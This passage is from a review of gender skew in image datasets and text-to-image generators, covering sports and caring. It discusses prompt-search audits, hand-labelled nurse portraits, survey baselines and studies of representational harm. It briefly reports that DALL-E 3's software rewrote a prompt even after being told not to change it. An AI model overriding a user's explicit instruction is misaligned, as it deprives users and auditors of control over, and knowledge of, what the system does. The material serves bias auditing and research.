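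The gender label given to the baby could also distort the count, as in the cluster of activities with sons, but the effect is probably small. Some of the images without a clear gender showed only infants, which suggests that the model often labels babies "unclear".

Keeping the mixed images and labelling the carer would also show whether the man in a family picture is helping or only present, which the filter hides.

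### Why 60% is a high share

All five generators tended to produce more men than women. The tendency was strongest for occupations and places, while for objects the most common female share was about 40%. Few of the 91 clusters of places had more women than men. Among the clusters that Girrbach and colleagues name, only schools (68%) had a higher female share than childcare places (60%). A share of 60% is only slightly above half, but it is far above what these generators usually produce for a place.

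The same baseline makes the result for baseball less striking. Places for parking and storage had a female share of 10%, close to baseball's 7%. Women are probably scarce in pictures of baseball fields partly because they are scarce in pictures of places generally.

Other generators show a similar tendency. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) tested 100 prompts on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike. Of the 300 combinations of prompt and generator, 74.7% leaned towards men and 31.7% produced only men.

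### Searching for prompts that reveal a skew

Changing the prompt's opening words made little difference in the everyday-situations study. Prompts beginning with "an individual" produced slightly more men than those with other openings, and prompts beginning with "a person" produced slightly more women than average. Adding a description of the person or scene can have a much larger effect, and there are too many possible descriptions to test by hand.

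Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, automated the search. A language model writes a prompt piece by piece, with instructions not to mention gender. At each step, the program scores about 100 possible continuations and keeps the best ten:

score = log P(prompt) + λ × log P(target gender)

P(prompt) is the probability that the language model assigns to the wording, which keeps the prompt natural. P(target gender) is the average probability that the image will show a man, or a woman if the search is for women. A small classifier estimates it from ten unfinished images. The number λ sets how much gender counts relative to natural wording. The researchers then removed any prompt that revealed the gender, for example through a pronoun, and generated ten images from each remaining prompt.

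The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model. Prompts from the language model alone produced 69% men, and searching for prompts that produce men raised this to 91%. Searching for prompts that produce women raised their share from 27% to 66%. With prompts about a person doing an activity, the search for men produced 73% men and 7% women, while the search for women reached only 52% women. Activities that this model associates with men were evidently easier to find.

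These averages do not separate sports from caring, but some of the example prompts involve one or the other. A prompt for a sports coach with a team cap and a whistle produced 89% men, probably eight of nine usable images. Ordinary prompts for nurses produced 52% women and 40% men. The search found additions to the prompt that raised the share of women to 87%, and others that raised the share of men to 61%. A medical professional in a lab coat was a man in 67% of images when holding a stethoscope and in 30% when holding a clipboard. With about ten images per prompt, that difference could easily be due to chance.

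The method is most useful for checking a model that developers have already corrected. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to reduce bias produced 49% men on a standard list of occupation prompts, but the search found prompts on which it produced 76% men. A model can therefore pass a fixed test and still produce skewed images when users add ordinary details.

However, a search for extreme cases cannot show how skewed typical images are. The search was also less effective on newer models, reaching at most 68% men with Flux and 71% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Plitsis and colleagues got higher shares, 81% and 79%, by simply telling a language model to write subtly male-leaning prompts. The search may have done worse because they used a reduced version for these two generators, with one unfinished image per prompt instead of ten.

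An auditor could test sports and caring without searching every possible prompt by fixing the start as "a person playing football" or "a person feeding a baby" and letting the program complete it. If no natural ending produced many female footballers, it would be much harder to dismiss the association of football with men as an effect of the prompt's wording.

### Three thousand nurses, all women

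In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) tested prompts for five hospital jobs on six openly available generators: SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image, HiDream-I1-dev and HunyuanImage 2.1. Each prompt asked for a portrait of the worker, either without an adjective or with "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral". They generated 100 images for each combination of generator, job and wording, and labelled all 15,000 by hand. Because portraits usually show one person, they had to replace only 68 images that showed a mixed-gender pair or nobody.

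All 3,000 generated nurses were women. If a generator produced a man for one nurse in 100, the chance of seeing no men in its 500 images would be less than 1%.

The adjectives made no difference for nurses but a large difference for some other jobs. Men appeared in 5% of FLUX.1-dev's portraits of surgeons when the prompt included "beautiful" and in 67% when it included "corporate". With SDXL, 20% of paramedics were men when the prompt included "beautiful", compared with 82% when it had no adjective.

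The result for nurses is stronger evidence of a stereotype in some generators than in others. All of FLUX.1-dev's nurses were women, but so were 77% of its surgeons and 91% of its paramedics, so its nurses were only somewhat more female than its other hospital staff. Qwen-Image drew no female surgeons or hospital directors and made only 7% of paramedics women, yet all of its nurses were women. Vandewiele and colleagues say they also tested sports but give no figures.

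The setting does not seem to matter either. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) prompted FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image for people in 92 occupations, with no setting, a setting that fit the job, such as a clinic, or an unrelated one, such as a supermarket or a park. In each generator, 99% of nurses were women, and the share differed by at most five percentage points across the three types of prompt. The generators therefore associate women with the word "nurse" rather than with hospitals. The occupations include athletes, but the result the paper highlights for them is an athletic build, not gender.

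These prompts all use job titles, so the baby-care prompts in the everyday-situations study are better evidence about caring as an activity.

### A conflicting result for SDXL

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, found far more male nurses when they tested 20 occupations on four generations of Stable Diffusion, with 100 images per job from each. Men made up 35% of nurses in version 1.5, 41% in version 2.1, 40% in SDXL and 42% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Yet SDXL is among the generators for which Vandewiele's team found no male nurses and Kolli's team found almost none. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, also labelled SDXL's images by hand and found only women among 50 nurses.

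Labelling errors are one plausible explanation. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program, with a setting that makes it return a label even when it finds no face. They also ran SDXL at 512 × 512 pixels, half the width and height it was built for, which can distort faces.

But their own check suggests that DeepFace did not mislabel women this often in general. One author examined 50 images by hand and found two mistakes, when there would have been about eight if DeepFace had mistaken 40% of all women for men. The errors would have to be concentrated among nurses, perhaps because of caps and masks. The prompts may also have contributed, since some asked for a nurse at work and DeepFace could have labelled a patient or a doctor instead. For portraits at least, the hand-labelled results deserve more weight.

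### Is the stereotype fading in newer models?

Gupta and Brown measure skew as the distance from an even split between men and women. Skew rose from 28.9 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 32.5 in SDXL, then fell to 29.1 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They conclude that newer models are not reliably fairer.

A different comparison suggests that the newest of the four is the most stereotyped. Ten of their occupations are historically male and ten historically female. The female share for each group can be worked out from their published averages:

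| Model | Historically male jobs | Historically female jobs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6% | 40% | 34 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 4% | 41% | 37 |
| SDXL | 4% | 35% | 31 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 5% | 55% | 50 |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced more women than the earlier models, but almost all of the extra women were in historically female jobs. The female share of social workers, for example, was between 20% and 29% in the three older models and 55% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The new share is closer to an even split and to the actual workforce, but the change also makes gender depend more on the job. A developer who measured only the distance from an even split would see an improvement. The shares rely on DeepFace, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. None of the 20 occupations is in sport.

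The study also reports that the results became more sensitive to wording. The standard deviation across five phrasings rose from 9.6 points in the oldest model to 13.3 in the newest. But each phrasing had only 20 images, so if a job's true share were 60% men under every phrasing, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 11 points. The increase is therefore weak evidence that wording matters more in newer models.

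Girrbach and colleagues found that larger generators were not noticeably less biased than smaller ones, and that all five generators ranked the activities in a very similar order.

### Commercial generators that rewrite the prompt

Hammad and Sowah compared two openly available generators, SDXL and Stable Cascade, with two commercial ones, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Meta's Emu. They generated 50 images for each of 30 prompts, most of which named a profession. DALL-E 3 produced more women than men for 28 of the 30 prompts. Women made up 82% of the surgeons in DALL-E 3's images, 18% in Emu's, 2% in SDXL's and none in Stable Cascade's.

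This was probably because OpenAI's software rewrote every prompt before generating the image. It turned "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When the researchers added an instruction not to change the prompt, the software rewrote it anyway, this time describing a Middle Eastern man. The image model therefore received prompts that named a gender, even though the researchers' own prompts did not.

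When software rewrites a prompt before the image model receives it, an audit of the images still measures what users see, but it is hard to tell which part of the system produced the result. Suppose the software adds "woman" to 80 of 100 prompts about football and "man" to the other 20. If the image model follows the text, the auditor will count 80% women, although the same model might produce 2% women from the original prompt. OpenAI's interface returned the rewritten prompts, so an auditor could save them and count the genders they specify.

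Rewriting also changed the pattern for nurses. In SDXL's images, all the nurses and 2% of the surgeons were women. For DALL-E 3, the published average across the four generators implies that about 84% of nurses were women, almost the same as for surgeons. This figure is rough because another average in the paper does not match the figures it summarises. If it is right, an auditor would find a strong skew towards women in nursing when using a 50% baseline, but hardly any stereotype when comparing nurses with surgeons.

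The only prompt about sport was "an athlete". The gender split in the images differed significantly from even for DALL-E 3, SDXL and Stable Cascade, but not for Emu. These tests do not show which gender was more common, so they cannot show whether rewriting turned a surplus of male athletes into a surplus of female ones.

A user's location may also influence the images. The researchers used Emu through WhatsApp. When the account had a Pakistani phone number, 86% of the politicians Emu generated appeared with a Pakistani flag. The flags were Ghanaian when the number was Ghanaian. The researchers did not test whether the number also changed the mix of men and women.

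These are older versions, and companies can change the rewriting without announcing it. Gupta and Brown also ran a small test of GPT-image-1, a later OpenAI generator. Thirteen of the 20 nurses it generated (65%) were women, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. It produced fewer men than the Stable Diffusion models for programmers, firefighters and cleaners, but all 20 of its construction workers were men.

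### Video

Two studies have tested Sora, OpenAI's video generator. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) looked at appearance, behaviour and occupation, and found that Sora generally followed traditional stereotypes. All the secretaries it generated were women. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) tested 30 videos per occupation, with and without an added instruction meant to reduce bias.

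The second study's prompts asked for a person's face on a grey background. This makes gender easier to label and removes clues from the surroundings, but nobody in such a video is playing a sport or looking after anyone. Prompts that put a man and a woman in the same scene would make better use of video. An auditor could ask for two parents in a kitchen with a crying baby, or two friends in a park with a football, and count how often the man or the woman picks up the baby or kicks the ball.

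## Judging whether a skew is a stereotype and whether it does harm

The female share for an activity is usually compared with one of three baselines, each based on a different assumption. Using one half assumes that men and women should appear equally often in every activity. Using the dataset's overall female share assumes that the rest of the collection is a fair reference, so a general shortage of women does not count as a skew in any one activity. Using women's actual share of participants assumes that the dataset should match real participation, and it requires a survey of the same activity, place and period.

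### Women playing sports in ManyNames

Women and girls made up 30.2% (527) of the 1,746 people in the sports images that Harrison and colleagues analysed. In the surveys they cite, women were 43.9% of American college athletes in 2019 and 45% of the English adults who took part in a sports activity in 2020.

| Baseline | Women expected among 1,746 people | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| One half (50%) | 873 | 19.8 |
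| ManyNames as a whole (47.6%) | 831 | 17.4 |
| Participation (about 45%) | 786 | 14.8 |

Women are underrepresented by all three baselines, and the gap is far larger than the margin of error of about two points.

The 47.6% share of women in ManyNames is a weak baseline because it includes the people playing sports. The published significance test implies that this figure covers about 3,600 people. If they include all 1,746 sports players, women must be about 64% of everyone else. Women's share in the sports images is then 34 points below their share in the other images, compared with 17 points below the overall figure. But it is only 2.5 points below the 32.7% in Visual Genome, the parent collection. An auditor who uses a dataset's overall share as a baseline therefore has to say which dataset it comes from and whether it includes the activity being studied.

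### Counting people or counting hours

Participation figures also depend on what a survey measures. The latest American ones come from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), for which interviewers asked about 6,100 people aged 15 or over what they had done on one day in 2025. The last column of the table assumes equal numbers of men and women in the population:

| Activity | Measure | Women | Men | Women's share |
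|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, exercise and recreation | took part that day | 21.1% | 25.7% | 45% |
| | hours per day | 0.26 | 0.43 | 38% |
| Caring for children in the household | took part that day | 20.8% | 13.5% | 61% |
| | hours per day | 0.48 | 0.24 | 67% |
| Helping adults outside the household | took part that day | 5.3% | 6.1% | 46% |
| | hours per day | 0.07 | 0.07 | 50% |

Women are 45% of the people who do sports on a given day, the figure Harrison and colleagues use, but they account for 38% of the hours. Hours are arguably the better baseline for photographs, since someone who plays for two hours can be photographed for longer than someone who plays for one. By that baseline, the gap in ManyNames is about eight points, roughly half the published gap.

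Neither figure is a close match. The survey category includes dancing and billiards, while the ManyNames sports are mostly baseball, board sports, skiing and tennis. The photographs, which people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, are also older than the surveys. A proper comparison would need the hours women and men spent on each of these sports at the time.

Figures for general activity are even less suitable because they include activities such as walking, which was the most popular, with 22.9 million people, compared with 3.5 million in team sports. Sport England's *England is getting more active but not everyone is benefiting* (2026) reports that 62.2% of women and 67.3% of men did at least 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week in the year to November 2025, which would make women about 48% of active adults. For children in England, Youth Sport Trust's *Latest Active Lives Children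 and Young People data demonstrates progress* reports that 46% of girls and 52% of boys were active. Sport England scheduled newer figures for children for December 3, 2026.

### The same comparison for caring

The time-use figures support the idea that women do more childcare, but not that they do more of every kind of caring. Among adults living with a child under six, women spent 2.8 hours a day on childcare and men 1.7. Women spent 1.3 hours a day on physical care, such as bathing and feeding, and men 38 minutes. Men were slightly more likely than women to help an adult from another household, but that category includes any favour, so it is a poor measure of looking after someone who is ill.

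The best caring figure to compare with these is the 88% female share for baby care in generated images, which is 38 points above an even split. There is no single figure for the generators' overall female share, but they generally produced more men than women, so 88% must be more than 38 points above it. Women account for about 67% of the time spent on physical care of young children, and 88% is 21 points above that.

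Part of those 21 points could come from how the two sources treat couples. When parents bathe a baby together, the survey records time for each, whereas the image audit discarded pictures that showed a man and a woman. If mothers spent two hours a day on baby care and fathers spent one, with 50 minutes of the father's hour alongside the mother, mothers would account for 88% of the time when only one parent is present. That much overlap is unlikely, but some is normal, so the real excess is probably smaller than 21 points.

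The comparison is not possible for real photographs, because Garcia and colleagues did not publish a female share for caring in PHASE. If that share were 60%, it would be above one half and above the collection's overall female share, but below women's share of the hours spent on childcare.

Women are 62% of the nurses in FACET, which is 12 points above one half but 25 points below their 87% share of American nurses. The second gap is approximate because the photographs are not all American. An auditor could still report either too many female nurses or too few, depending on the benchmark.

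### Should a dataset mirror the world?

The choice between these baselines depends partly on what the dataset is for. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers who try to remove gender associations from word embeddings seldom make clear whether they want to describe the world as it is, prescribe how it should be, or match what people expect.

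Mirroring the world lets anyone check the target against a survey and spares developers from deciding how much sport women ought to play. It also preserves information. A collection with equal numbers of men and women in its childcare images would hide the fact that American women spend twice as much time as men caring for the children they live with, which matters to anyone studying unpaid work.

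The main objection to using participation rates as the target is that they are partly a product of stereotypes. Harrison and colleagues note that Western societies long excluded women from sport or discouraged them, and that women's participation has been rising since the 1960s. A dataset that matches participation in one decade presents a stage in that history as normal. Harrison and colleagues also argue that showing few women in sport is harmful in itself and helps to limit women's choices. But if participation is not the target, someone has to choose another. An equal split is not obviously right for every activity, and it would be odd to require one in a collection about a men's league.

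A third position is that the right mix depends on the use. A captioning model has to describe female skateboarders correctly however rare they are, so it needs enough pictures of them, but not a particular female share, and its error rates should be similar for women and men. An image generator given the prompt "a person feeding a baby" has no correct gender to show, and its developer cannot avoid choosing a mix. This position seems the most sensible for a system with one purpose, but it gives less guidance to the makers of a general collection such as LAION-400M, who cannot know what others will build with it.

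People who disagree about mirroring can still agree that the main findings show a skew, because the 30.2% for sports is below both participation and one half, and the 88% for baby care is above both. They would disagree about FACET's nurses, because 62% lies between the two targets.

### Which associations people recognise as stereotypes

A clear skew may not match any stereotype. To find out which associations people recognise, Wang and colleagues asked 80 Americans, half of them women, about the 80 objects labelled in COCO. For each object, 11 to 30 participants said whether Americans stereotypically associate it with men, with women or with neither. More than half of those asked chose a gender for only 13 objects, and nobody chose one for 18, including keyboards and carrots.

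Seven of the 13 were associated with men, and four of those were sports objects: baseball bats, baseball gloves, skateboards and sports balls. Other sports equipment was more neutral. Six of 18 people associated snowboards with men, and five of 21 did so for surfboards. For tennis rackets, two of 14 chose men and three chose women. A captioning model that wrongly calls a tennis player a man is therefore making a gender mistake, but probably not one most Americans would call a stereotype.

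The COCO object most closely related to caring is the teddy bear, which four of 20 people associated with women. A second survey, of 120 people, covered the 600 objects in OpenImages, and at least half of those asked saw a stereotype in 249 of them. The 20 objects that people most consistently associated with men include footballs, football helmets, golf balls, skateboards and sports equipment. The corresponding list for women includes a doll but nothing a carer would use. Most people considered an infant bed stereotyped, but the paper does not report which gender they associated it with.

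These answers can also be used to check whether the formulas for bias amplification detect stereotypes. If they do, the objects with the highest scores should be the ones people named. In COCO, the top 13 objects by the original formula included seven of the 13 stereotyped ones, compared with about two expected by chance. In OpenImages, the overlap was 50%, compared with about 42% by chance. The later directional formula was no better at finding stereotyped objects, although it assigned the right gender to all 13 in COCO. A high amplification score is therefore weak evidence of a stereotype.

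Participants also explained their answers. Of the reasons for calling an association a stereotype, 45% were descriptive, such as that women are often seen with handbags, and 22% referred to an occupation or role. The most common reason for calling a stereotype harmful (40%) was that it discourages people from doing something. One participant said that associating women with dining tables makes people look down on a man who cooks dinner. Equivalent examples for caring and sports would be a man who is reluctant to work in a nursery and a girl who is reluctant to play football, but the researchers did not ask about either.

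### Five kinds of harm in a caption

Harm can affect the people in a picture as well as those who look at it. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, concentrate on the people depicted. Representational harm comes from how a group is depicted or described, as distinct from denying its members a job or another resource. They divide it into five types, which they took from earlier work on image tagging. The examples here are invented:

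| Type of harm | What happens | In a caption about sport | In a caption about caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying self-identification | A system assigns people an identity without their consent | "A man on a snowboard", for a nonbinary person | "A woman feeding a baby", for a carer who is a man |
| Reifying social groups | A system treats a link between looks and a group as natural | "Man" for every footballer with short hair | "Woman" for every carer with long hair |
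| Stereotyping | An oversimplified belief about a group supports an unfair hierarchy | "A man with a baseball bat", when there is no bat | "A mother and her child", for a nanny at work |
| Erasing | A system fails to recognise people, or things associated with them | "A woman on a lawn", for a footballer during a match | "A baby in a high chair", when a father is feeding it |
| Demeaning | A system presents a group as lower in status | "Girls playing basketball", for adult women | "A female changing a nappy" |

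The naming gap in ManyNames is closest to erasing. Calling one female surfer a "woman" is accurate and does little harm, so any harm comes from the pattern across many images.

Audits that label strangers as men or women risk the first two types of harm themselves.

The researchers measured stereotyping by looking for words in captions that the image did not support. They ran VinVL, then a leading captioning model, on 17,360 COCO images, and 65% of its captions contained at least one such word. About two thirds of these cases involved something that did not seem to be in the picture. They stress that 65% is an upper limit, because many of the apparent errors came from incomplete labels or from the dictionary they used, which, for example, counted "couple" as an overly specific word for a group.

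They then kept only the words most strongly linked to one group:

link = P(group and word) − P(group) × P(word)

The cut-off was 0.005, so the method is poor at finding stereotypes about caring. Suppose a third of the people are women, and "nurse" appears with 0.5% of the images, always with a woman. The link is 0.005 − 0.33 × 0.005, or about 0.003, so the method drops the word despite the strongest possible association. To pass, a word that appeared only with women would need to occur with at least 0.75% of the images, or about 130 of them. Words for common sports could pass much more easily.

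In another test, closer to the ManyNames study, the researchers checked whether VinVL mentioned visible objects equally often for men and women, after allowing for the objects' size and position. The rates differed for 23 of the 500 most common objects. Ties, for instance, appeared less often in captions of women. But a 95% confidence interval excludes zero by chance about one time in 20, or for about 25 of 500 objects, so some or all of these differences could be accidental. The same test could show whether a model mentions a woman's tennis racket as often as a man's.

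Demeaning words were rare. The researchers counted four patterns, including calling women "girls" and calling Black men "boys". At least one appeared in 27 of VinVL's COCO captions and 178 of the human ones, and "girls" was the most common. The model probably produced fewer because it uses a smaller range of words than people do.

### Which errors upset whom

Wang and colleagues (2024) studied people who see a model's errors. They distinguished experiential harm, in which someone reports feeling bad, from pragmatic harm, a measurable change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. In each error, a photo search wrongly found an object in a picture. The error could reinforce a stereotype (an oven in a picture of a woman), violate it (an oven in a picture of a man) or be neutral (a bowl).

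In the first survey, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found such errors, from 0 to 9. The objects were an oven, a hair dryer, a necktie and a baseball glove. In the second, 300 people rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt about errors involving 60 objects from OpenImages. The table shows how much worse people rated errors that reinforced a stereotype:

| Survey | Compared with | Women | Men |
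|---|---|---|---|
| First | neutral errors | 1.06 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| First | stereotype-violating errors | 0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Second | neutral errors | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Second | stereotype-violating errors | 0.25 | −0.34 |

Women consistently found stereotype-reinforcing errors worse, though by at most about one point on a ten-point scale. Men in the second survey found stereotype-violating errors worse. The men's result came mainly from 13 objects that people wear, such as lipstick and necklaces. For the other objects, women still rated reinforcing errors 0.49 points worse, and men's ratings showed no significant difference.

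Wang and colleagues suggest that men may see lipstick on a man as a threat to masculinity, or that the reaction reflects hostility to transgender people. They conclude that developers should give less weight to complaints based on intolerance, rather than simply minimise whatever upsets people. This is reasonable, but it is a moral judgement, so the survey alone is not enough to decide which errors are worst.

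The evidence applies to sports only loosely. The first survey included a baseball glove among its four objects, and the second included football helmets among its 13 wearable objects, but the paper gives no separate ratings for either, so the results don't show whether people mind when a model finds a football helmet on a woman or fails to find one. None of the objects related to caring for someone.

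### Do such images change what people believe?

To test for pragmatic harm, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 600 people to see one of three kinds of search results. Each page had eight photographs, five correct and three wrong. The first two pages showed results for "oven", and the wrong photographs showed women on the first and men on the second. The third, neutral page had the same photographs as the first, but the search was for "bowl". The five correct photographs showed both an oven and a bowl, so these two pages differed only in the search word. Other participants saw equivalent pages for hair dryers and toothbrushes.

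Participants then tagged one picture and wrote a caption for another, as if they were paid annotators. They also answered questions about who uses ovens, who tends to be the homemaker, how warm and competent women are, and how they felt about women. None of the 11 measures showed a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

The null result does not rule out a small effect. With about 200 people per condition, the study had only an even chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, and less after the correction. The researchers think the effects of such images are too gradual and diffuse to show up in one brief session. Most participants had also seen the stereotype about women and ovens many times, so three more pictures could add little.

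Other experiments have found mostly small effects. According to Wang and colleagues, *Unequal representation and gender stereotypes in image search results for occupations* (2015) and *An image of society* (2021) found that skewed search results slightly changed people's estimates of how many women work in an occupation. Such results can also weaken people's sense that they would belong in it. The search experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, described earlier, found a slight effect on how people rated occupations. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022) found an effect for occupations that few people have preconceptions about, such as peruker, a maker of wigs.

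Together, these results suggest that images influence people most when they have no firm belief already. If so, a few pictures of male footballers or female nurses would change most adults' beliefs very little. The effect might be larger for an unfamiliar sport, or for young children who have not yet learned which sports are supposed to be for boys. This is an extrapolation from experiments on occupations and household objects.

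Whether the null result counts against the claim of harm depends on how harm is defined. In their 2022 captioning study, Wang and colleagues describe representational harm as affecting people's beliefs and attitudes about a group, an effect that an experiment can in principle confirm or refute. Harrison and colleagues treat the underrepresentation of women as harmful in itself, so under their definition an experiment on viewers' beliefs could show that the harm is greater than they thought, but not that there is none.
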